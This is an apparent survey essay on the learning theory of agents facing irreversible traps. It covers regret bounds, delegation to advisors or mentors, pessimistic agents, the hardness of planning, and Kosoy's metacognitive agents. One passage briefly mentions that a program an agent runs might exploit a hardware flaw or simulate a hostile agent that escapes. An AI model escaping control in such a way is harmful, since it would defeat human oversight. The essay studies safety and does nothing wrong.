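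In the regret bounds, ε is roughly 1/√T, so they become informative only after about 2^30 attempts, which matches the time an exhaustive search takes. With lights, two different locks never respond to an attempt in the same way. For small ε, the opponent can then choose at most one lock, so the agent can type that lock's password and the coefficient is zero. The coefficient thus distinguishes two environments that K, P and τ cannot.

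*Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) proves that the worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least about T · dec(ε)/log T, if the coefficient is large enough compared with ε. Foster and colleagues also prove an upper bound that nearly matches, apart from the difficulty of estimating the model. For a finite class, that difficulty grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. There are about 2^K programs of length K, so the logarithm is about K. Estimation is therefore no harder than it is for Solomonoff's predictor, and any exponential factor must come from the coefficient.

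### When the true environment is not in the class

All the bounds so far assume that the class contains the true environment. Appel and Kosoy consider this unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, since the world is far more complex than any model the agent could compute. Even AIXI can have this problem, since its class may not include an environment that contains another AIXI.

Their solution is to use models that specify the environment only partly. Such a model assigns each action a convex set of probability distributions. In each round the environment may pick any distribution from the set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. One of their examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the movement of objects fairly well, but the model gives only a range of probabilities for how people behave.

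Regret also needs a different benchmark. Each model has a guaranteed value, which is the highest expected reward per round that some action secures against the worst choice from the model's set. The regret is T times this value minus the agent's total expected reward over T rounds, in the worst environment consistent with the model. Kosoy calls this general approach infra-Bayesianism and the resulting measure infra-Bayesian regret. If a model specifies only that action A gives a reward of at least 0.7, the agent has to average about 0.7 per round in the long run, even if A actually gives 0.8. If several models are true, it has to match the highest of their guaranteed values.

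Measuring regret against the best action in hindsight would be more demanding. Appel and Kosoy cite a result for robust MDPs in which this kind of regret grows exponentially with episode length.

Their algorithm forms its beliefs through a simulated betting market:

1. Each model has a bettor, and the market's odds serve as the current prediction of what each action will do.
2. The algorithm chooses a distribution over actions that minimises a softened version of the decision-estimation coefficient for this prediction.
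3. After the outcome, the bets pay out. A bettor whose model is true makes a profit on average when the prediction lies outside the model's set.
4. The odds keep the total wealth constant, so no bettor can profit forever. With N models, this limits the sum of all expected squared errors to ln(2N/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ.

For N = 2^30 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the limit in step 4 is about 40, however many rounds the agent plays. One extra bettor always bets that rewards will be lower than predicted. In the example, the prediction is 0.9 but the action's reward is only 0.8. No model's bettor would correct this, because 0.9 is consistent with "at least 0.7".

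Appel and Kosoy prove upper and lower bounds on regret from the size of the softened coefficient. Leaving out the difficulty of estimation, they obtain the following rates:

| Coefficient shrinks like | Regret is at most about | Regret is at least about |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | the lower bound does not apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

The upper and lower bounds do not match, but they are enough to determine which classes have regret below T^c for some c < 1, provided that estimation is feasible. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm achieves this. For robust MDPs with S states, A actions and T episodes of length H, one algorithm has regret of order H · √(S³ · A · T), up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is not known whether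 an efficient one can achieve a similar rate.

Leaving parts of the environment unspecified can also make the guarantee empty. A robust model could specify the rules of the lock but not the password. The environment may then reject whatever the agent types, so the guaranteed value is 0 and every agent meets it. A grouping that is too coarse has a similar result.

Falling into a trap does not add to the agent's regret here either. A model's guarantee has to hold in every round, whatever the agent did before. In the heaven-and-hell pair, any model that guarantees a reward of 1 for the right action is false, because the action no longer yields that reward once the agent has started with the wrong one. The theorems also require a finite class, or one that finitely many models can approximate well, and the same model has to apply in every round. They do not cover a universal prior over environments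 in which the agent has a single life without resets.

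## Can an agent that asks for help learn among traps?

Before its first action, an agent facing the heaven-and-hell pair has no evidence about which action is fatal. A helper who knows could tell it in one reply. Several researchers have studied agents that can hand a decision to such a helper, called an advisor or mentor. An agent that hands over every decision gains nothing from its own learning, so these researchers try to prove bounds on both the regret and how often the agent asks for help.

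In the version Kosoy calls delegative reinforcement learning, the agent has one extra action, which is to delegate. When it does, the advisor picks an ordinary action, which affects the environment as if the agent had taken it. The agent then sees the advisor's choice and the new state.

### What the advisor has to know

Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if two conditions hold in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that lowers the attainable long-run reward, and so never enters a trap.
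- With a probability above ε, the advisor takes an action that is optimal for an agent that plans far enough ahead.

An advisor needs little skill to meet the second condition. A bandit has no traps, so even an advisor who pulls arms at random is sane. Unless all the arms were equally good, an agent that always delegated to this advisor would have linear regret, so the agent has to become better than its advisor to achieve sublinear regret.

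The first condition is strict, because it allows no fatal mistakes at all, however rare.

### The algorithm

The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses. Each one describes an MDP and also an advisor, by giving the probability of each action the advisor might take in each state. Under every hypothesis, the advisor is ε-sane for that hypothesis's MDP. The agent knows the reward of each state. It then uses a cautious form of Thompson sampling:

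1. Draw a hypothesis at random from the current beliefs and adopt its optimal policy for the next L steps.
2. Before each action, check all the remaining hypotheses. If the advisor would never take this action in this state under one of them, delegate. Otherwise, take the action.
3. Update the beliefs on the new state and, after a delegation, on the advisor's choice.
4. Discard every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If the agent was following one of these, it takes any action that passes the check in step 2 until the L steps are over, and delegates if there is none.
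5. After L steps, return to step 1.

The check works because the real advisor takes only safe actions. As long as the true hypothesis remains on the list, any action that passes the check is one the real advisor might take, even if the agent has never seen the advisor take it in that state.

In the heaven-and-hell pair, suppose the agent draws ν_A and wants to start with A. Under ν_B the advisor never starts with A, so the agent delegates. The advisor takes the action that leads to heaven, and the agent has no regret.

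Discarding hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks. Otherwise, a far-fetched hypothesis under which some useful action is fatal could make the agent delegate repeatedly. An agent that plans further ahead has more to lose, so it should use a smaller threshold η.

### The regret bound

Kosoy proves that the Bayesian regret per step is at most a constant times

η·N + b/L + √((1−γ) · L · ln N / η) + (1−γ) · L · ln N · (1/ε + m) / η².

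Here m is the number of actions, and b measures how much reward the agent can lose through a repairable mistake, much like the bias span. The term η·N accounts for the risk of discarding the true hypothesis, and b/L accounts for changing plans every L steps. The square-root term is the usual loss from learning by Thompson sampling, and the last term comes from delegation.

If η shrinks like (1−γ)^(1/4) and L grows like (1−γ)^(−1/4), all four terms shrink like (1−γ)^(1/4). Over a horizon T, this corresponds to total regret of order T^(3/4). With 1−γ = 10⁻⁸ and all other factors left out, the loss per step is 0.01.

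Over its whole life, the agent delegates on the order of (1−γ)^(−1/4) times, or 100 times in this example, again ignoring the other factors. This bound is probabilistic, so the agent may occasionally need more. The number stays small because every delegation in step 2 is informative. The advisor would take the action in question with probability above ε under the hypothesis the agent is following, but with probability zero under another surviving hypothesis. The advisor's choice is therefore evidence about which hypothesis is wrong, and the agent can gain only ln N units of information in total.

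### The number of hypotheses

The bound on the average regret grows like N^(1/2) if the agent chooses η and L well. To get a guarantee for each single hypothesis, Kosoy multiplies by another factor of N, which gives

regret per step ≤ constant · N^(3/2) · (1−γ)^(1/4),

times factors that depend on ε, m, b and ln N. Leaving those aside, the bound says something only if N^(3/2) · (1−γ)^(1/4) is below 1, so the horizon 1/(1−γ) has to exceed N⁶.

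| Hypotheses N | Horizon for a useful bound on the average | Horizon for a useful bound in each hypothesis | Horizon for a 1% loss in each hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ |
| 1,000 | 10⁶ | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁶ |
| 2²⁰ | about 10¹² | about 10³⁶ | about 10⁴⁴ |

At one step per second, 10³⁶ steps take about 3 · 10²⁸ years.

The theorem does not apply to a universal prior, which has infinitely many hypotheses with unequal weights. One could keep only the programs of up to K bits, but there may be about 2^K of them, and the horizon would have to exceed 2^(6K) steps, which is about 10⁵⁴ for K = 30. An agent with a horizon of 10¹⁸ steps could consider about 1,000 hypotheses, roughly the number of ten-bit programs. Each program would have to describe the advisor as well as the environment.

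Some of this is probably slack in the proof, and Kosoy expects that other bounds are possible, for example in terms of the numbers of states and actions. But the password game shows that no bound for sane advisors can avoid a large dependence on N. (This argument is derived from her definitions and is not in her paper.) The lock contains no traps, so an advisor who types random digits is sane for every password. The agent learns nothing about the password from this advisor and has to search through all N = 2ⁿ possibilities, so its horizon must be at least of order N.

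Even an advisor who knows the password may not help this algorithm. The agent delegates to find out which actions are safe, not which are best. If the advisor sometimes mistypes a digit, both digits pass the safety check at every step, so the agent never delegates.

### A countable prior and a more rational advisor

An earlier paper, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2017), does cover infinitely many hypotheses. It allows any countable class of environments, including those that depend on the whole history. Only the advisor sees the rewards, so the agent has to learn its goal as well as its environment from the advisor's choices.

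The advisor has to be nearly rational, and more so at longer horizons. Roughly, the probability that the advisor takes an action must fall exponentially with the share of lifetime reward that the action loses. The rate of this fall, β, has to grow faster than t^(2/3), where t is the horizon.

In the comments on her post, Kosoy gives an example with three actions. One is a trap that ends all rewards, one pays 0 and changes nothing, and one pays 1 and changes nothing. The agent does not know which is which, so it has six hypotheses. To put numbers on the example, let t be a million and β be 10 · t^(2/3), or 100,000:

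- The trap loses practically everything, so the advisor chooses it with a probability of about e^(−100,000).
- The useless action loses a millionth of the lifetime reward. The advisor therefore prefers the good action only by a factor of e^(0.1), or about 1.1.

On its own, the advisor would earn little more than half of the possible reward. But if the agent delegates 10,000 times, it sees the advisor take the good action about 500 more times than the useless one. That difference is five times the typical chance fluctuation, so the agent can safely repeat the more frequent action for the rest of its life.

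The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two losses. The agent in her proof delegates when every action has an expected loss above 1/(β · t^(1/3)). Over t steps, its own actions therefore lose at most about t^(2/3)/β. It delegates about t^(2/3) times and loses about 1/β each time, so delegation also loses about t^(2/3)/β. Both losses approach zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

This argument works for finitely many hypotheses. To extend it, Kosoy proves that a countable class is learnable if every finite subset of it is. At each horizon, the agent considers only the first n hypotheses, and n grows slowly enough for the learning to keep up. With such an advisor, the class of all computable environments is therefore learnable, including those with traps. The theorem gives no rate because it does not specify how slowly n must grow.

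*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017) then weakened the assumptions about the advisor to roughly those of the 2019 paper. The post still proves learnability for a countable list of hypotheses, but it requires finite MDPs and an agent that can see its rewards. Kosoy thought the result would extend to a much larger class, though not to arbitrary environments. Her theorems therefore cover finite MDPs with a weak advisor and general environments with a strong one, but none of them combines the weak advisor with the universal prior.

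### Avoiding catastrophe without a prior

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025), the agent sees an input at each step, such as a medical image, and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent has no Bayesian beliefs about the environment. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities for the actions taken is the chance of surviving all T steps. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

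In the first version of their paper, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define regret as the mentor's chance of surviving all T steps minus the agent's. They want this regret to tend to zero as T grows, which is much stricter than wanting the average regret per step to tend to zero. Suppose an agent takes a 1% risk at 1,000 steps out of a million and no risk at the others. Its average risk per step is only 0.001%, but its chance of surviving all the steps is about 0.004%.

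A mentor alone is not enough, because the agent has to know when to ask. The paper assumes that it can transfer knowledge between similar inputs. If μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe at input x, and the mentor takes action M(x), then

|μ(x, M(x)) − μ(x, M(x′))| ≤ C · (distance between x and x′)

for some constant C. For example, a spot of 3 mm on an X-ray usually calls for the same response as one of 3.1 mm.

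Even with this assumption, an agent that rarely asks can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would avoid. The proof in the 2024 version divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and an answer about one section gives no information about any other. With C = 1 and 10,000 sections, a wrong action carries an average risk of 1/40,000 and never more than 1/20,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about e^(−11), or 0.001%.

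The agent therefore needs to know something about the mentor too. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes do no lasting harm. A class is simple enough if it has finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of errors an adversary can force on the best predictor of the mentor's actions. Finite VC dimension, a weaker condition, is enough if the inputs do not concentrate too heavily on a few places.

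The algorithm predicts the mentor's action with a standard learning method and occasionally asks the mentor, at random, to check its predictions. It also asks whenever it has not seen the mentor take the predicted action on a similar input. This limits the harm from each mistake, while the learning method keeps the number of mistakes low.

### From survival to reward

The 2024 version left open whether an agent with a mentor can also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets, while asking for help less and less often. Plaut and colleagues show that it can, using essentially the same algorithm, in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, whose final version appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026. The result holds even if there are infinitely many states and the agent never sees the same one twice.

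Regret here compares the agent with the mentor when both start from the same state and each follows its own path. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, the regret is T − 1. The proof bounds how far the agent's states can drift from the mentor's. A departure from the mentor's path can add at most about T to the regret, so if the total risk of departure tends to zero, the regret grows more slowly than T.

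If n numbers describe a state, both the regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithms and other factors. The dimension n matters a great deal, because the agent has to ask in every region of the state space that it visits:

| Dimension n | Exponent of T | Share of steps with a question at T = 10⁹ | Horizon at which this share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.6% | 10⁸ |
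| 2 | 5/6 | 3% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 11/12 | 18% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 39% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 201/202 | 90% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could improve them. They also note that a 2012 result by Ronald Ortner and Daniil Ryabko has the same exponent for infinite MDPs without traps. So adding both traps and a mentor does not worsen the exponent in this kind of problem.

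For the survival problem alone, the total regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)) with the same number of questions. In one dimension, the regret in the 2024 version falls like T^(−1/3) instead of T^(−1/4), but it requires about T^(5/6) questions instead of T^(3/4).

This regret bound grows much more slowly with the number of hypotheses than the bound in Kosoy's theorem. It is proportional to the Littlestone dimension of the policy class, which is at most log₂ N for a class of N policies. For N = 2²⁰, this factor is at most 20, whereas Kosoy's factor of N^(3/2) is about 10⁹. As in pure prediction, each answer is correct by definition and can rule out half of the remaining policies.

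This advantage comes with a lower standard, since the agent only has to do as well as the mentor. If the mentor always pulls the worse arm of a bandit, an agent that copies the mentor has zero regret by this measure but linear regret by Kosoy's. With a mentor, the password game is easy even if the mentor doesn't know the password, because the agent then has a benchmark that is easy to meet.

The theorem does not cover a universal prior over mentors. For any finite list of inputs and any choice of actions on them, some program stores those choices in a lookup table, so the class of all computable policies has infinite dimension. The mentors in the impossibility proof are such tables, so no algorithm that asks for help at a vanishing rate can have a single bound that covers every computable mentor.

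Plaut and colleagues also note that their agent has to measure the similarity of states perfectly, although reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still an open problem in machine learning, and that their algorithm needs too much computation to run in practice. They criticise Kosoy's approach because Bayesian updating is intractable without strong assumptions. They also say that her regret bound grows linearly with the number of states, but the bound in her paper contains the number of hypotheses, not the number of states.

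### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, stay closest to the universal prior. Their agent accepts any countable class of environments, including Hutter's, and any countable class of mentor policies, as long as both classes contain the truth. At each step it does the following:

1. Rank the environments by their current probability and keep the most probable ones until their total exceeds β, say 95%.
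2. Find the policy with the best worst case over these environments. Call its worst-case value Y.
3. Draw one environment and one mentor policy from the current beliefs, and let X be the value of following that mentor in that environment.
4. Ask the mentor to act if X exceeds Y by more than a random positive margin, or if Y is zero. Otherwise, follow the policy from step 2.

If the agent keeps both environments of the heaven-and-hell pair, either action might lead to hell, so Y is zero and the mentor chooses.

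Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's value in the limit is at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help tends to zero. The agent can do better than the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2. The agent eventually takes the better action more than half of the time, however pessimistic it is.

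The comparison starts from the agent's current situation, as in asymptotic optimality, so earlier mistakes do not count as regret. The theorem also gives no rate. Protection against traps comes from a separate theorem about events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, and let μ_E be an environment that behaves like the true one until E and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, the agent cannot distinguish μ_E from the true environment by experience. If μ_E is among the environments kept in step 1, any plan that causes E immediately has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks. Under the dogmatic prior, the same kind of threat kept AIXI from doing anything useful.

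The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, rather than the mentor, is at most

(1 − β) / w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the prior weight of μ_E. For this theorem, the class has to consist of all environments within some limit on computing time and memory, and a program within a similar limit has to be able to recognise E. The designers don't need to know what E is.

The weight w(μ_E) brings back the factor 2^K. If μ_E takes 30 bits to describe and has a weight of 2^(−30), keeping the risk to at most 1% requires 1 − β to be about 10⁻¹¹. The agent must then plan against environments that together hold all but a hundred-billionth of its belief. Cohen and Hutter answer that a long period under the mentor's control would raise the weight of the true environment before the agent takes over.

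The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause a harmless or useful event either unless the mentor has caused it first. The agent can choose better among familiar kinds of outcome, but it leaves most innovation to the mentor.

### Who knows which actions are safe?

All these results assume that someone already knows how to avoid the traps. The lower bound makes some such assumption unavoidable. Kosoy argues for using an advisor because people already know how to avoid the traps in any task they can perform. Much of this knowledge is intuitive and hard to write down, so she prefers to let the agent learn it by watching the advisor.

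The agent also needs a reason to trust the advisor, because bad advice would mislead it just as a false sign would. Kosoy's theorem excludes bad advisors by requiring the advisor to be sane under every hypothesis, but a prior over all computable pairs of environments and advisors would include them.

In 2018 a critic asked Kosoy why anyone should assume that an advisor avoids every catastrophe and sometimes acts optimally. To judge an action halfway through an AI's plan, the advisor would have to understand the plan and much of the AI's picture of the world. Kosoy agreed that this was a real problem. An advisor who acts sanely alone may still be unable to take over from an AI, because the advisor can't see the reasons for the AI's earlier actions.

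Kosoy's proposed solution is a diary in which the advisor records their reasoning as fully as possible. The diary is part of the environment, and the agent learns to keep it as the advisor would. When the advisor has to take over, they can read the reasons for the current plan there. The critic gave the example of an AI building a nuclear reactor for an advisor who doesn't understand reactors, and objected that requiring the AI to explain its plan in the diary first would just be requiring transparency. Kosoy accepted the comparison but argued that transparency would not need a separate technique. The advisor would not build a reactor without first seeing an explanation, so the agent would not do so either.

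The diary makes the assumption more plausible but does not remove it. Kosoy had no formal analysis of the idea. The definition of an ε-sane advisor requires safe choices in every state, including states that only a more capable agent would bring about. The advisor would have to judge correctly, from a written explanation, whether each step in building the reactor is safe.

In another answer, Kosoy replaces the advisor's knowledge with the advisor's beliefs. She proves that if the agent's prior treats those beliefs as well calibrated, the agent eventually does about as well as the best policy, judged by the advisor's beliefs. So building such an agent is a good decision from the advisor's point of view. But if the advisor wrongly believes that a fatal action is harmless, the agent may take it.

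*Merely Sane Advisor* describes even the weaker assumption as "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". The assumption also rules out the use that interested Kosoy most, an AI that prevents catastrophes people cannot prevent themselves, because the advisor must already be able to avoid them all. She later extended the theory to advisors who have a small probability of causing lasting harm.

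## What can an agent do about traps without a helper?

An agent without a helper can still learn in an environment with traps if it can safely find out which actions are fatal, as it can from the truthful sign in the heaven-and-hell example. Suppose a machine has two levers. One gives a reward of 1 every time the agent pulls it, and the other breaks the machine, which then gives no reward ever again. The agent considers each lever equally likely to be the good one. The machine also has a test button, which gives no reward but lights a lamp above the good lever.

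Without the button, the two arrangements are a heaven-and-hell pair, and the Bayesian regret is T/2. With the button, the agent presses it once and then keeps pulling the lever under the lamp, so its Bayesian regret is 1. The button makes the prior learnable and, over a million steps, cuts the regret from 500,000 to 1.

### How hard is it to plan around traps?

The best plan is obvious for the two levers, but it can be practically impossible to find when there are more hypotheses. In her overview *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy states without proof that traps make Bayes-optimality intractable even for a small number of deterministic MDPs with few states. She adds, also without proof, that even approximating it is NP-hard, as is checking whether a given prior is learnable. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy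 to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

The following construction, which is not from her posts, supports them. An agent passes n switches in a row and sets each one up or down. Each hypothesis specifies three settings, such as "switch 2 up, switch 5 down, switch 9 up". As soon as the agent chooses one of these settings, it goes to heaven and gets a reward of 1 forever. If it passes the last switch without choosing any of them, it goes to hell. There are m equally likely hypotheses, and each is a deterministic MDP with n + 2 states.

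While the agent is still among the switches, it knows only that none of its settings so far was one of the three. A deterministic policy is therefore a list of n settings, and it leads to heaven under exactly those hypotheses for which the list contains at least one of the three settings. At a long horizon, the Bayes-optimal policy is the list that works for the most hypotheses. The prior is learnable exactly if one list works for all of them. Otherwise every policy leads to hell with probability at least 1/m. Deciding whether one list works for all the hypotheses is 3-SAT, which is NP-hard.

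This is hard only if the number of hypotheses grows with the problem. In a deterministic MDP, the agent's situation consists of its current state and the set of hypotheses it has not yet ruled out. With 100 states and 10 hypotheses, there are at most 102,400 situations, which a computer can easily go through. With 100 hypotheses, there may be about 10³².

### Expanding the set of safe actions

Kosoy therefore looks for kinds of priors that a computer can check quickly. One candidate is a procedure she calls the expanding safety envelope. Each hypothesis comes with a list of safe actions for each state. No action on the list may lower the attainable long-run reward, and for every state the list has to include an action that is optimal for an agent that plans far enough ahead. The list may leave out other safe actions. The agent then does the following:

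1. In each state, find the actions that are on the lists of all remaining hypotheses. If it reaches a state with no such action, the procedure has failed.
2. Choose at random among these actions until it has learned what they do in the states it keeps returning to.
3. Discard every hypothesis that contradicts what it has seen.
4. Add the actions that are now on all the remaining lists, and return to step 2. Stop when there is nothing to add.

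On the machine with two levers, the test button is at first the only action on both lists. The agent presses it, the lamp above lever A lights up, and the agent discards the hypothesis that A is fatal. Lever A is on the one remaining list, so the agent can pull it. Without the button, the two lists would have no action in common and the procedure would fail at the first step.

A longer example shows why the agent repeats the steps. Suppose the good lever pays only 0.5 but also opens a second panel. This panel has two more levers, one that pays 1 and one that breaks the machine, and its own test button. The agent uses the first button to find the good lever, pulls it to open the second panel, and uses the second button to find the lever that pays 1. If it wastes no steps, its regret is 2. If it chooses at random among the safe actions, its regret is 4.5 on average. Without the buttons, the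 least possible Bayesian regret is about 3T/4.

Kosoy argues that a computer can feasibly predict whether the procedure will succeed on a given prior. Under each hypothesis, the number of separate groups of states in which the agent can settle is at most the number of states.

The procedure can fail even on a learnable prior. Take two switches and two hypotheses. Setting switch 1 up leads to heaven under both. If the agent sets it down, switch 2 has to be up under one hypothesis and down under the other. If the lists contain every safe action, both settings of switch 1 are on them, because the agent still has a chance to reach heaven afterwards. Choosing at random, it sets the switch down half of the time and then has no safe action left. If the lists contain only the optimal actions, the agent sets switch 1 up and the procedure succeeds. The result thus depends on how someone has drawn up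 the lists. (This example is also not from Kosoy's posts.)

She leaves open what regret bounds hold for the priors on which the procedure works. She also leaves open whether one can find, for an arbitrary prior, the most probable set of hypotheses on which the procedure works, though she suspects that this is feasible only approximately.

### When safety is only probable

A universal prior also contains environments in which the lamp lights up above the wrong lever. Suppose an accurate lamp is 1,024 times as likely as one that is always wrong. After the test, the lever under the lamp is still fatal with probability 1/1025. Pressing the button again doesn't help, because a lamp that is always wrong would light up above the same lever. The strict procedure therefore never adds either lever. An agent that pulls the lever under the lamp anyway has Bayesian regret that grows in proportion to T.

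A lamp that makes independent errors is much less of a problem, even if it is wrong on one press in ten. The agent can press until the lamp has lit seven more times above one lever than above the other. This takes about nine presses on average and leaves about a one in 4.8 million chance of error. The agent is still never certain, but it needs only about ln T presses to keep the regret small.

| Test | What the agent does | Bayesian regret over a million steps |
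|---|---|---|
| None | Guesses | 500,000 |
| Always right | Tests once | 1 |
| Wrong in 10% of presses, independently | Tests until one lever leads by seven | about 9 |
| Always wrong with probability 1/1025, otherwise always right | Tests once | about 977 |

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says that under a rich prior the agent can discover new safe actions only approximately. Kosoy expects that no tractable algorithm can guarantee optimal behaviour if the agent sometimes takes risks. She hopes for a weaker guarantee that whenever the agent's beliefs are close to a prior on which the procedure works, the agent will do well from then on, apart from a loss that depends on how close they are. In the last row of the table, the agent's beliefs differ by 1/1025 from a prior without the false lamp, and it loses about a thousandth of the reward.

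Kosoy sums up the idea as a rule that the agent should be optimistic about uncertainty it can resolve with little loss and pessimistic about uncertainty that it could resolve only by risking a large loss. Plain optimism fails because it leads the agent to pull an untested lever. Under this rule, the agent would leave the lever alone, but it would try an unknown button if it knew that the worst outcome was one step without reward. She claims only that the rule may be good enough, not that it gives Bayes-optimal behaviour.

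The rule could also improve regret bounds where no real traps exist, because a single quasi-trap can badly weaken the usual bounds. If the agent can learn to avoid the quasi-trap from experiments that lose little reward, the bound should not have to account for it. Kosoy expects that treating quasi-traps like traps would give much stronger bounds.

### Settling for part of the best reward

For many NP-hard problems, researchers know or conjecture what share of the best possible result a fast algorithm can guarantee. Kosoy proposes to look for a similar result for planning under a prior. Let V(π) be the expected reward of policy π under the prior, π* the Bayes-optimal policy and π₀ some simple baseline policy. She measures success by the ratio

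(V(π) − V(π₀)) / (V(π*) − V(π₀)),

which is 1 for the Bayes-optimal policy and 0 for the baseline.

The row of switches shows that this can't work for every prior and every baseline. An agent that sets the switches by coin toss reaches heaven with probability 7/8, because it fails only if it misses all three settings. Johan Håstad proved that beating 7/8 by any fixed margin is NP-hard, even if some list of settings works for every hypothesis. A fast algorithm can always find a list that works for at least 7/8 of the hypotheses, which can serve as the baseline. A policy with a ratio of 0.1 would then reach heaven with probability at least 7/8 + 0.1 · 1/8 whenever a perfect list exists. Håstad's theorem rules out a fast method for achieving this ratio or any other fixed ratio above zero. Kosoy's overview does not draw this conclusion. More modest goals remain possible, such as a ratio that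 shrinks as the problem grows, or a fixed ratio for priors with more structure.

Kosoy also asks whether finding the Bayes-optimal policy is even harder than solving the NP-hard puzzles above. If so, she thinks it much less likely that anyone will find the best achievable ratio.

### Learning by running programs

Her most ambitious proposal concerns what she calls metacognitive agents. Such an agent can act in the world, and it can also run any program and see its output. It uses a learning algorithm to form beliefs about programs it has not run, just as it might about levers it has not pulled.

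The agent can then use a universal prior without being able to calculate it. It starts from the short statement "the world is a random draw from the universal prior". The implications of this statement depend on the outputs of all the programs, which the agent doesn't know. Each possible assignment of outputs to programs gives one version of the prior, and the agent averages over these versions, weighting each by how likely it thinks that version is. Kosoy calls a prior held in this indirect way "quoted". As the agent runs more programs, it learns more about what the quoted prior implies, and its plans should come closer to Bayes-optimal behaviour.

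This works only if running programs is safer than pulling levers. Kosoy thinks it reasonable to assume that most programs have no irreversible harmful side effects, so an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations by trial and error. She acknowledges exceptions, such as a program that might exploit a hardware flaw or simulate a hostile agent that then escapes. An agent certain that computations are harmless would take no precautions against such programs. She suggests slightly varying the code on each run, so that the agent does not reliably run a particular dangerous program.

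In a simplified version of the proposal, the agent can calculate what its prior predicts after any history, so it can rehearse in simulation, where a visit to hell has no consequences. In the example with the row of switches, it could try many lists of settings against all m hypotheses and might notice that one simple pattern, such as "all odd-numbered switches up", always works. If there is no pattern, the search is as hard as before. The agent repeats these rehearsals as its beliefs about the world change, so it can use a pattern that appears only after some real experience.

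An agent can use rehearsal to work out what its hypotheses imply, but not to learn which of them is true. In the heaven-and-hell pair, it would still have to guess however many simulations it ran. Metacognition therefore helps with the difficulty of planning but does not change the lower bound on regret.

Kosoy compares her proposal with logical induction, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues' method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. She objects that its guarantees concern beliefs rather than success in the world, and that they give no useful rate because the method learns from a fixed sequence of theorems. She thinks a metacognitive agent should choose which programs to run. As a starting point, she suggests existing algorithms that identify an unknown finite-state machine by running it on chosen inputs and correcting wrong guesses. The number of questions these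 algorithms need grows polynomially with the number of states.

None of this has yet led to a regret bound. In a later comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy called metacognitive agents increasingly important but added that "an in-depth analysis is still pending". In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding proposal, she lists them as one of her group's three main topics and expects them to explain how an agent can navigate traps. The 2025 paper on robust decision making by Appel and Kosoy does not supply the missing bound, because its measure of regret does not count falling into a trap.

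### How do people avoid traps?

Humanity has survived so far without an outside advisor. Kosoy suggested in 2018 that this is mainly because people live in a favourable environment and, on some level, know it. A single person or a small group can hardly lead all of humanity into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely try the same unusual policy at once. History then resembles episodic learning, with each human life as one episode. She noted that this explanation is not encouraging about the risk from AI.

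A critic replied that people avoid traps by thinking, as when they phased out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, and avoided nuclear war. Nobody is born with the necessary knowledge or could discover it alone in one lifetime. Kosoy answered that her account allows for this, because knowledge passes from one generation to the next. She also found the CFC example weak, because people acted only after some damage was visible, and some traps leave no time to act by then.

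She then proposed a more general condition, which applies the idea of the expanding safety envelope on a larger scale. Evolution, humanity and individual people form a series of learners, each more powerful than the one before and each starting from what its predecessors have learned. The environment is favourable if each learner, given that knowledge, can explore its own level with little risk. For example, if the first learner has a one-in-a-million risk per step of falling into a trap and needs 10,000 steps to gather the knowledge for the next, its total risk is about 1%.

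The critic doubted that anyone could explore the present level in this way, since that would include starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence. Kosoy replied that people already know enough from earlier levels to rule this out. But the critic pointed out that if a Thompson sampling agent gave a 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war is beneficial, it would have a 5% chance of starting one on each draw. After 14 draws, the chance of war would be above 50%.

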